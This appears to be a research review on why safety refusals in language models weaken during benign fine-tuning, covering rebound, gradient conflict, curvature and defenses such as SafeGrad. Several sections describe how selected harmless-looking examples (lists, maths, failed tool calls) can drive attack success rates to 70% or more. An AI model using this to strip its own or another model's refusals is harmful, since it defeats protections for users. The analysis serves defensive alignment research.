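Suppose again that the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large. If fine-tuning moves the model 0.5 units away from the alignment data, it moves it only 0.00005 units away from the pretraining data. The model would lose much of its alignment but almost none of its general knowledge of language.

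This gives a plausible reason why refusals are more fragile than other abilities, but it does not imply that more safety training leaves a model less safe. In the spring analogy, adding safety data stiffens the weak spring, so the same force should stretch it less. More safety data should therefore make safety last longer. That would fit *Safety Pretraining* (2025), where models pretrained with safety data became only slightly less safe after benign fine-tuning on mathematics.

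The theorem also assumes that the model learns D₁, D₂ and D₃ together, as one mixed dataset in which each source counts in proportion to its size. Real models learn them in sequence, so the theorem can't account for forgetting, which depends on the order of training. The last dataset can also have an influence far beyond its size. Fine-tuning a finished Llama model on one hundred Alpaca examples raised the ASR from 0% to 85.7%, but the same examples would have no noticeable effect if they were mixed into trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

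The proof relies on other assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that the datasets are independent and that text probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution in each dataset, although refusals are far more uniform than web text. It also requires D₃ to be much smaller than D₂, but a set of 100 benign examples is not much smaller than a set of 256 refusals.

The direction of the effect is also a problem. Ji and colleagues define their normalised compression rate as a constant minus the relative code length, so it rises when the code gets shorter. They prove that the rate rises for both D₁ and D₂ as D₃ grows. Taken literally, this means the model gets better at predicting both older datasets, but they interpret the rise as worse compression. The proof is therefore stronger support for the ratio between the two changes than for the claim that alignment deteriorates.

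### The resistance and rebound experiments

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. Ji and colleagues tested two predictions, which they call resistance and rebound.

Resistance means that it is harder to train a pretrained model away from its original behaviour than back towards it. The team fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets of ordinary instructions, truthful answers and safe answers. They saved a copy of each model after each third of the data and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forwards) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For safe answers, the smallest gap was 0.2320 backwards against 0.2327 forwards, and the largest was 0.2277 against 0.2709.

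The consistency is impressive, but the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If the earlier version gave simpler or more repetitive answers, those answers would be easier to learn from any starting point. Each model was also learning to imitate another version of itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on an unrelated harmless task.

Rebound bears more directly on whether extra safety training can do net harm. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one version, the examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews. In the other, they were safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models with less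 positive training. Scores dropped steeply at first, then levelled off.

The effect grew with model size in tests on Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew with the amount of pretraining in versions of TinyLlama, a small model, trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The team saw elasticity in a 72-billion-parameter model too, but only with film reviews, so the result does not show that safety training rebounds at that scale.

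A model with more safety training can lose safety faster during benign fine-tuning and still remain safer than a model with less. Suppose two models start with safety gains of 80 and 40 points, and each loses a tenth of its remaining gain with every batch of new data. The first loses 8 points in the first batch and the second loses 4, but after ten batches the first still has about 28 points left and the second has about 14. For the more heavily trained model to become the less safe one, it must differ from the other in some way that its safety score does not show.

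Ji and colleagues reported that models with more safety training ended up less safe after a second stage of fine-tuning than models with less, which is evidence that additional safety training can do net harm. But the second stage trained the models on unsafe answers, which directly counteracts safety training. Benign data, such as recipes and summaries, is not meant to do this, so the rebound experiments cannot show that benign fine-tuning would have the same effect.

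### How rebound has held up

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the safety version of the rebound experiment with three random seeds. They used the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which avoids the problem of earlier safety training by the developer. After a short stage of ordinary instruction tuning, they trained the models on safe answers to BeaverTails prompts for different lengths of time, then on unsafe answers.

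In this experiment, models fine-tuned on an opposing dataset quickly returned to their original level of safety, however long the earlier safety training had lasted. This supports the idea that safety training is easy to reverse. It does not support the stronger claim that more safety training leaves a model worse off, because all the models fell back to about the same level.

The models also did not return fully to their original state. Huang and colleagues took Gemma models whose safety had fallen back to the starting level and measured how well they still predicted the safe answers from the first stage. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for the model without safety training, −1.152 after 128 steps of it and −1.041 after 1,024 steps, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 25%, 32% and 35%. Models with more early safety training also relearned safe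 behaviour faster. A simple pull towards the pretrained model does not explain why these traces remain.

There is some evidence that benign fine-tuning pulls models back toward the pretrained model, as elasticity predicts. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on different sets of 3,000 Dolly examples. Each set contained examples with large gradients (which produce large weight changes), examples with moderate gradients, or a random selection. The large-gradient examples left both models' predictions closer to the pretrained model's and further from the aligned model's. They also damaged safety the most, with an attack success rate of 15.1% for Llama, compared with 4.9% after the moderate-gradient examples.

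Bach and colleagues then checked whether the large gradients pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones. The link was modest, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the last layer and no clear effect in the middle layers. The parts that showed the link also differed between the two models. Every run for a given model started from the same aligned version, so the study measures forgetting and cannot show whether a model with less safety training would have ended up safer.

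Guo and colleagues' experiment is a better test of whether rebound extends to benign data, because it varies the amount of safety training. The copies with 10,000 extra refusals ended safer than those with 256 in 12 of the 14 comparisons, the opposite of what we would expect if more safety training always led to a worse outcome. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, started from base models and never used fewer than 1,000 safety examples. Rebound might still occur in other conditions, but it does not explain why the copies with 256 extra refusals did worst here.

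### Narrow refusals as a possible cause

Huang and colleagues offer a theory in which a model's safety score is not the only thing that matters. It also matters how varied the model's safe answers are. Let S be the share of answers that are safe, from 0 to 1, and η the learning rate. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single token, one training step changes safety by about

change in S = η × S(1 − S) × (R + F)

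F is the pull of the new data. It is positive if they resemble the model's safe answers more than its unsafe ones, and it should be small if they have nothing to do with safety. R is what Huang and colleagues call the rebound force:

R = −S × C(safe) + (1 − S) × C(unsafe)

C measures how concentrated the answers of each kind are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers, so it is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it is equally likely to give any of ten answers.

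Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are safe and that its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If it always refuses in the same way, then

R = −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89

If its refusals are also spread evenly over ten possibilities, then

R = −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08

The two models start out equally safe, but the pull away from safety is 11 times as strong for the one with identical refusals. Each step of supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the data and lowers the probability of the model's current most likely answers, in proportion to how likely they are, so a single dominant refusal loses more probability than ten less likely ones do.

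Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts. The least varied set used a single refusal sentence, and the next used ten. The third used safe answers written by another model, and the most varied used those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic or technical. The team then fine-tuned the models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca.

Models with narrower safety data lost their safety faster in both cases, even when the team compared them from the same level of safety. The Alpaca result matters most because it shows a difference under benign fine-tuning. The learning rate was one-fiftieth of the one Guo and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, so the effect does not depend on such harsh training. However, the models had trained on the prompts used to test them, which may exaggerate how much safety the varied data produced. The experiment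 also compares kinds of safety data, not amounts, and includes no model without safety data. It therefore shows that some kinds of safety training last longer than others, but not that narrow safety training is worse than none.

Narrowness could still help explain why 256 refusals did worse than 10,000. Five passes over a small set of explicit refusals might teach a model a few stock phrases, while a larger set from the same source would contain more varied wording. Both copies would start with an ASR of 0%, but benign fine-tuning would undo the first copy's refusals more easily. Guo and colleagues did not measure how varied the refusals were. Even if they were narrower in the small-dose copy, that would explain only why it did worse than the large-dose copy. For it to end up less safe than the released model, the extra training must also have weakened the refusals that the model already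 had.

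## How much of the damage comes from conflicting gradients?

Benign fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals more when gradients conflict, meaning that the weight changes that teach the new task also undo part of the safety training. Gradient conflict is a common explanation for the damage, but in the most direct test, fine-tuning on the least conflicting examples avoided only between a tenth and a little over a quarter of the usual rise in attack success rate (ASR).

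### How to test for a conflict

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If a step with learning rate η follows only the task gradient, the safety loss changes by about

change in safety loss ≈ −η × (g_task · g_safe)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If the inner product is negative, the step raises the safety loss and the gradients conflict. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction).

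Suppose a model has only two weights, with a task gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (0, 1). The inner product is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, and the cosine is about −0.32. To first order, a gradient descent step on the task loss with learning rate η lowers that loss by 10η, since 10 is the squared length of the task gradient, and raises the safety loss by η. All the conflict is in the second weight, so removing that component from the task gradient leaves (3, 0). A step along this new gradient still lowers the task loss by 9η and leaves the safety loss unchanged.

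The general formula, for use only when the inner product is negative, is

g_task′ = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) × g_safe

where ‖g_safe‖ is the length of the safety gradient. This is called projection. The new step keeps a fraction 1 − cos² of its progress on the task, which is 0.9 in the example.

### From multi-task learning to SafeGrad

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced projection for networks that learn several tasks at once. Their method, PCGrad, compares each task's gradient with the others in random order and removes the part that opposes them. In their view, conflict alone isn't harmful, because the average of all the gradients still points towards better overall performance. It becomes harmful when one gradient is much larger than another and the loss also has high curvature, because a step then helps the dominant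 task less than expected and hurts the other task more. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. PCGrad also needs the random order to work well, which suggests that removing the opposing part may not always be right.

Ordinary benign fine-tuning follows only the task gradient, so nothing offsets that gradient when it conflicts with safety. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and keeps 100 safety examples of its own. At each step, the method computes the task and safety gradients, projects the task gradient if they conflict, and then adds the safety gradient. In the two-weight example, the possible updates compare as follows:

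| Update | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Task gradient alone, (3, −1) | −10η | +η |
| Projected task gradient alone, (3, 0) | −9η | 0 |
| Both gradients, no projection, (3, 0) | −9η | 0 |
| SafeGrad, (3, 1) | −8η | −η |

Simply adding the safety gradient cancels the conflict here, so a good result from SafeGrad does not by itself show that projection was responsible.

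Yi and colleagues tested the method with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. The table averages results over five proportions of harmful data. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Model and task | Harmful score, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful score, SafeGrad | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, SafeGrad |
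|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, film reviews | 49.4% | 4.0% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, news topics | 42.0% | 3.9% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, mathematics | 33.2% | 3.8% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 53.1% | 2.9% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, film reviews | 45.5% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 95.0% |

Part of the improvement came from a better safety loss. With 20% harmful data, SafeGrad reached a harmful score of 11.7% when it trained on example refusals, and 4.4% when it trained the model to match the original aligned model's full predictions on the safety prompts. Mixing safety examples into the customer's data without projection gave 32.7%. Some of the 21-point difference between 32.7% and 11.7% could come from weighting rather than projection, because SafeGrad gives the safety examples as much weight as the customer's data at every step, whereas 100 examples mixed into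 1,000 make up only about a tenth of the training.

The results also come from partly harmful data, where the gradients conflict more than they do with benign data. The cosine between the two gradients was −0.16 when all the customer's data were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and 0.02 when none were. With benign data, then, there was on average no conflict for projection to remove, even though Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that fine-tuning on benign data weakens refusals.

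### Where an average can hide a conflict

A cosine near zero for the whole model could hide conflict at particular steps or in particular components. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on harmless film reviews, the gradients conflicted in "a large fraction" of steps, but it gives no percentage. However, its safety loss is unusually demanding because it requires the model to refuse even when the neurons that contribute most to recognising harmful requests are switched off. A released model has not learned to do this, so the safety gradient is probably larger than for ordinary refusals and may point in a different direction. The frequency of conflict therefore depends on the safety loss as well as the data.

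In this experiment, accuracy on the reviews was 92% when the team projected one of the two gradients, chosen at random, at each conflict. It was 66% when they projected both, and 59% with no projection, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The arithmetic of a single step does not predict these gaps, since all three versions lower the task loss by 9η on average in the two-weight example. Unequal gradient sizes and curvature, the conditions that Yu and colleagues identified, may explain the gaps. Because the model was learning safety and the task at the same time, the result shows that simultaneous safety training can obstruct a task, but not that earlier safety training does.

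Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for conflict in individual attention heads. For each head they calculated

conflict = (1 − cosine) / 2

using one gradient from harmful prompts and another from general knowledge questions. They multiplied the result by a measure of how much the model's general ability depended on that head, compared with its refusals. They then safety-trained either all the heads, the quarter with the highest scores or the quarter with the lowest. The table gives average scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

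| Model | Before safety training | All heads trained | Highest-scoring quarter trained | Lowest-scoring quarter trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1 | 36.8 | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.9 | 49.9 | 54.8 | 73.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.5 | 26.1 | 19.3 | 32.5 |

Training the lowest-scoring quarter of the heads preserved the most ability in all three models. Compared with training the highest-scoring quarter, it also made Llama and Qwen slightly safer but left Mistral 5 points less safe. Applying PCGrad to all the heads raised Llama's general score from 36.8 to 59.7 with almost no loss of safety, but it lowered the safety score by 12 points in Qwen and 14 in Mistral.

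These losses are an alignment tax, because the safety training came second. They also don't isolate the effect of conflict, since Cai and colleagues found that neither half of their score predicted the loss well alone. The researchers also trained only one type of weight in each head. Still, if benign fine-tuning conflicts with safety in a similarly small set of heads, a cosine computed over the whole model could easily miss that conflict.

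### Which examples do the damage

Individual training examples also differ in how much they weaken safety, and both the size and the direction of their gradients seem to matter. Bach and colleagues selected examples by gradient size, which does not show whether training on an example works against safety. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another, and averaged the attack success rate over the four stages.

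| Examples used | ASR | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 59.1 |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 58.9 |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 60.9 |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 60.1 |

Training only on examples with moderate gradients removed most of the damage without reducing task performance. Training on fewer examples cannot explain the improvement, because selecting examples at random helped so little. In two other models, choosing the examples with the smallest gradients also lowered ASR, but it reduced task performance by nearly 2 points.

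Capping gradient size barely helped, with an ASR of 31.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from particular examples, not just from large updates. However, the cap is a weak test of this because their optimiser, AdamW, already rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. Their evidence on direction is also weak, since they found only a modest link between large gradients and the direction back towards the pretrained weights.

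Stronger evidence that direction matters comes from an earlier experiment by He, Xia and Henderson (2024), which Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, summarise. It gave each benign example z a score of

g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

where g_harm comes from harmful answers and g_safe from refusals of the same requests. The score is high when an example pushes the model towards harmful answers and away from refusals. Fine-tuning on 100 high-scoring examples raised ASR to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. The selected examples contained nothing harmful and were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

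Reddy and colleagues applied a similar idea to all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open post-training dataset. To make this feasible, they computed compressed gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. They tested the resulting models against GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. Removing the examples reduced the attack's success by up to 22% across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and largely preserved their other abilities. It worked better than having a language model flag unsafe examples. The removed data included failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems, which a content filter would be unlikely to flag.

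### Fine-tuning on the least conflicting examples

If conflict were the main cause of the damage, fine-tuning on examples with little conflict should leave refusals mostly intact. Guo and colleagues tested this with the three versions of Llama 3.1 8B from their experiment on extra refusals. They fine-tuned each version on 100 random Alpaca examples, or on the 100 with the least conflict according to one of two rankings. One ranking measured how closely an example's gradient matched the gradient from harmful data. The other used a method that Guan and colleagues published in 2025 for finding benign examples that break safety.

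| Extra refusals before fine-tuning | ASR before | ASR, random examples | ASR, least like harmful data | ASR, lowest in Guan and colleagues' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The biggest improvement was for the model with 256 extra refusals, whose ASR was 54.2% with the first ranking, compared with 83.0% with random examples. With the second ranking, the model with about 10,000 extra refusals did worse than with random examples. Averaged over the three models, ASR rose by 72 points with random examples, 52 with the first ranking and 64 with the second. Choosing low-conflict examples therefore avoided about 28% of the damage with the first ranking and 11% with the second.

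Guo and colleagues say in their introduction that low-conflict and random examples caused comparable damage, and that this rules out conflict as the primary cause, but a 29-point difference is hard to call comparable. The results better support their later conclusion that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but safety can collapse without especially conflicting examples.

The percentages are rough and could understate the role of conflict. The lowest-ranked examples conflict less than the others but may still conflict somewhat. The first ranking also doesn't compare examples with the safety gradient, so an example could look unlike harmful data and still make the model less likely to refuse. And the gradients change as the weights move, so an example that conflicts little at first may conflict more later in the five passes over the data.

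The harsh fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' experiment may also have reduced the effect of example selection. Random examples alone raised ASR to between 63% and 83%. In the 2024 experiment by He, Xia and Henderson, 100 random examples raised it only to 13%, so the choice of examples made a far larger difference. Conflict may therefore explain more of the damage when fine-tuning is gentler.

The test for conflict is also less informative when the model starts out well aligned. Safety training brings the safety loss close to a minimum, where its gradient, and therefore its inner product with any task gradient, is close to zero. SafeGrad's safety loss compares the aligned model with an identical copy at the first step, so its gradient there is exactly zero. Whether safety survives the next few steps depends mainly on curvature. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the damage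 from benign tasks is too systematic for a chance overlap of directions to explain.

### What a conflict implies about earlier safety training

Projection usually reduces performance on the new task only slightly. At the strongest conflict Yi and colleagues measured, a cosine of −0.16, a projected step keeps 97% of its progress on the task. SafeGrad's accuracy was within a point of ordinary fine-tuning in four of five comparisons and 6 points higher in the other. With example refusals, projection takes about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and with the more effective safety loss it takes nearly four times as much. NeuronGuard, which combines projection with other safeguards, lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points on four tasks with Llama, but by 7 points on mathematics with Qwen.

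These comparisons all start from an aligned model, so they show how best to fine-tune such a model, not whether developers should have aligned it in the first place. Conflicting gradients at that starting point predict forgetting, because the next fine-tuning step will raise the safety loss, but forgetting alone does not make the earlier alignment a net harm. A base model may show less conflict simply because it has little safety to lose.

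Gradient conflict is even weaker evidence of negative transfer. Ordinary fine-tuning never applies the safety gradient, so that gradient cannot slow learning of the new task, however strongly it conflicts with the task gradient. It can only do so when safety training continues alongside the task, as in NeuronGuard. Earlier safety training could still make the task harder to learn by leaving the weights at a worse starting point, but the cosine between the two gradients does not measure that.

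To connect conflict with net harm, researchers would have to vary both the earlier safety training and the amount of conflict in the later data. Guo and colleagues did this on a small scale. The three models ended up to 20 points apart with random examples, but within 2 points of one another with the examples least like harmful data. That might mean the amount of earlier safety training matters, for better or worse, because of conflicting examples. But with the other ranking, the gap was 9 points and the models came in a different order, and two seeds are too few to tell whether either pattern would replicate.

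## Why does safety fail even when the gradients do not conflict?

Near the end of safety training, the safety gradient is almost zero, but moving the weights can still raise the safety loss, and curvature determines how fast. Benign fine-tuning could therefore weaken refusals without any gradient conflict at the start. The two main studies disagree about whether safety-trained models sit in unusually sharp minima, so that claim is less certain. There is better evidence that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer.

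### A bound on the damage

Let θ be the weights after safety training and Δ the change that benign fine-tuning makes to them. To second order, the safety loss L becomes

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the safety loss and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction. At a minimum of the loss, g is zero, so only the last term raises the loss.

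The Hessian is symmetric, so Δ is a sum of perpendicular components a₁, a₂ and so on, each along a direction with its own curvature λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The rise in the loss is

½ (λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …)

Replacing every curvature with the largest, λ_max, can only increase this sum, and the squared components add up to the squared length of Δ. Therefore

rise in safety loss ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δ‖²

Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights by 0.1 and 0.2, a squared distance of 0.05. This change does much more damage at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

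| Minimum | Curvature along first weight | Curvature along second weight | Rise in loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Sharp | 200 | 1 | 1.02 | 5 |

If the loss is the negative log-probability of a refusal that the model originally gave 95% of the time, that probability falls to 92% at the flat minimum and 34% at the sharp one. At the sharp minimum, the damage is well below the bound because most of the movement is along the second weight, where the loss is flat. If all the movement had been along the first weight, the probability of the refusal would have fallen below 1%.

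The bound concerns forgetting. For extra safety training to do net harm through curvature, it would have to sharpen the minimum enough to cancel its own head start. Imagine a lightly trained model with a safety loss of 0.5 and a curvature of 20 in the direction that fine-tuning moves it, and a heavily trained one with a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 200. After both move a distance d, their losses are

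0.5 + 10d² and 0.1 + 100d²

The heavily trained model is safer up to a distance of about 0.067 and less safe beyond it. The same safety training could therefore help a customer who fine-tunes gently and harm one who fine-tunes aggressively.

### Do safety tasks end in sharper minima?

Ung and colleagues tested the bound in the experiment where they trained Llama 2 7B on safety and capability tasks in both orders. After the first task, they estimated the largest curvature of that task's loss by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian until the vector points in the direction of greatest curvature. This avoids computing the full Hessian, which would have about 49 quintillion entries for this model. They used 50 training examples per task, and checked the training loss and the size of the updates to confirm that the model was near a minimum.

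Training on two of the three safety tasks, ToxiGenQA (judging toxicity) and BBQ (answering questions that invite stereotypes), ended in much sharper minima than training on the capability tasks. Training on the third, SaFeRDialogues (replying gracefully to criticism), did not, and the model forgot that task much less. Across the tasks, curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting.

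That correlation is strong, but it apparently rests on only six data points, one per task. Averaging also hides large differences that curvature after the first task cannot explain. Starting from the same minimum, ToxiGenQA lost 4 points when CommonsenseQA came next and 38 when CommonsenseQA 2.0 did. Training on CommonsenseQA 2.0 must have moved the weights further, or in a more damaging direction.

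The learning rate results give the bound some further support. Raising the second task's learning rate, which usually moves the weights further, increased forgetting. Earlier research suggested that a high learning rate in the first task would lead to a wider minimum and so reduce forgetting. This prediction held for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but not for ToxiGenQA, perhaps because the model had learned too little at the lowest rate to have much to forget.

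### How training can bend towards safety-sensitive weights

If only a few directions matter for safety, it is puzzling that benign fine-tuning changes the weights along them. Suppose 1,000 directions are sensitive in a model with 8 billion weights. On average, a random update would have only one part in 8 million of its squared length along them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, by a team at Princeton University, proposes that the path of fine-tuning can start out perpendicular to these directions and then bend into them.

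The argument treats training as a smooth path that always follows the task gradient downhill. After a short time t, the change in the weights is

Δ(t) ≈ −t × g_task + (t²/2) × H_task g_task

The first term is the straight path given by the initial gradient. The second describes how training curves away from that path because the task gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g_task has no component along a safety-sensitive direction, H_task g_task may have one.

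A model with two weights shows how. Let the task loss be x + xy and the safety loss be 100y², so that only y matters for safety. At the start both weights are zero, the task gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is zero, so there is no sign of conflict. Training lowers x to about −t. But the task gradient for y equals x, which is now negative, so training starts to raise y, which reaches about t²/2. The safety loss is then

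100 × (t²/2)² = 25t⁴

The safety loss is 0.0025 at t = 0.1, 0.04 at t = 0.2 and 0.64 at t = 0.4, so each doubling of training time multiplies it by 16. If the task gradient had pointed partly along y from the start, y would have grown in proportion to t and the safety loss in proportion to t², so each doubling would have multiplied the loss by only 4.

The paper generalises this into a law that, early in training, safety loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time t under three conditions. Safety must depend on a few high-curvature directions, the task gradient must start nearly perpendicular to them, and the training path must bend into them. The paper assumes the third condition without measuring it, yet calls the resulting damage inevitable. The general proof also leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the law needs a further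 assumption, such as an exactly quadratic safety loss, as in the example.

If the theory is right, removing the conflicting part of the gradient only once, at the start, will not protect safety for long. Projection methods that recalculate the safety gradient at every step, as SafeGrad does, could still respond to the bend once it begins, and the paper acknowledges that continuously updated projections might work.

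Its experiments support the first condition. They measure curvature with the Fisher information matrix, which gives the average squared rate at which the log-probability of an answer changes as the weights move in a given direction. On 100 safe answers, a few directions accounted for most of the curvature.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and used the Fisher matrix to calculate how far each weight change went in safety-sensitive directions. This overlap score estimates ½ΔᵀHΔ up to a constant factor. The table shows the harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests after full fine-tuning.

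| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 random GSM8K examples | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to break safety | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The overlap score was clearly higher for the harmful answers and the bad financial and medical advice than for the first three datasets. But it did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from those three, even though the selected examples did far more damage to Llama than random Alpaca examples. The selected examples are the most relevant test here because their content is harmless, unlike the advice. The score also did not track harmfulness with LoRA.

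None of these experiments tests the bend or the fourth-power law. The team did not measure the bend, because that would have taken too much computation, and did not track safety loss over time. A sudden collapse in refusals would not be enough to confirm the law, because refusals can also collapse quickly when the training examples push against them from the first step. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) saw the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rise from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates on explicitly harmful examples.

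### Refusals outweighed rather than erased

To locate the damage, Guo and colleagues used the Fisher matrix to measure curvature in each part of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 100 harmful prompts with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions with correct answers. In the released model, the steepest direction accounted for 0.491 of the measured curvature for safety and 0.271 for science. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 0.718 and 0.223. Safety therefore depended on fewer directions than science did, though the curvature for science was also fairly concentrated.

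Training the model on about 10,000 extra refusals lowered the largest safety curvature roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while it fell further in the middle layers. In a model trained on science questions and then fine-tuned the same way, the curvature for science rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer.

The researchers interpret this as damage to a route that connects recognizing a harmful request to refusing it. However, the curvature rose during the fine-tuning that broke safety, so the rise may be a result of the damage rather than its cause. The bound uses the curvature before fine-tuning to predict how much harm a given change will do.

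They also examined how the model chose the first token of its answer, using the logit lens, which converts the network's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next tokens. They calculated a refusal margin, the highest score among words that begin refusals minus the highest score among words that begin compliant answers. Before benign fine-tuning, this margin was positive in the layers near the output. Afterwards, the refusal scores still rose through the later layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher.

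A further test ran the same prompt through the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned copy, then replaced the copy's internal state at one layer with the original's. Doing this at the last layer restored 96.9% of the lost refusal margin. The reverse replacement made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

This is weaker evidence about the last layer than it seems. The state after that layer almost completely determines the next token, so copying it should restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage occurred. Replacing earlier states restored less, which is more informative. This suggests that later computation matters, but the smaller recovery could also be because the team replaced the state at only one position and kept the fine-tuned model's states for the rest of the prompt.

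Other evidence supports the idea that the model still recognises harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on just 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that after benign fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts still produced clearly separate internal states in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning changed the model's recognition of harm only slightly and increased its internal tendency to comply much more.

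### Are safety minima sharp or flat?

Ung and colleagues found that safety tasks ended in sharp minima, while Guo and colleagues found that safety training flattened the loss. Both could be right, because they made different comparisons. Ung and colleagues compared safety tasks with capability tasks, each after training from a base model, while Guo and colleagues compared one model before and after more refusal training. The curvature of the loss on a safety task could fall during training and still end higher than on a capability task.

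The tasks and models also differed. Judging toxicity and answering multiple-choice questions are different from writing refusals, and the one safety task with free-form answers was not unusually sharp. Llama 2 had no earlier safety training and was trained for only 100 steps, whereas the released Llama 3.1 could already refuse and was trained for about 2,500 more updates.

The way each team measured curvature may matter most. Guo and colleagues' version of the Fisher matrix uses fixed refusals from the training set, and its values shrink as the model learns to predict them. Suppose a single number z determines the probability p of refusing, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Then

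measured Fisher value = (1 − p)²

true curvature of −log p = p(1 − p)

If training raises p from 50% to 95%, the Fisher value falls a hundredfold, from 0.25 to 0.0025, while the true curvature falls only about fivefold, from 0.25 to 0.0475. If benign fine-tuning then lowers p to 83%, the Fisher value rises almost twelvefold and the true curvature about threefold. Much of the reported flattening and sharpening could therefore reflect how well the model predicted the refusals. This does not explain why the last layer changed in the opposite direction from the middle layers.

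A loss can also be flat in most directions and steep in a few. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin", a region around a model's weights in which the model stays safe. It finds the same shape with different safety tests. *AsFT* (2025) reports that this basin is wide along the direction in which alignment moved the weights but narrow along harmful directions. Random changes to the weights would mostly miss the narrow directions, but training could move the weights along them.

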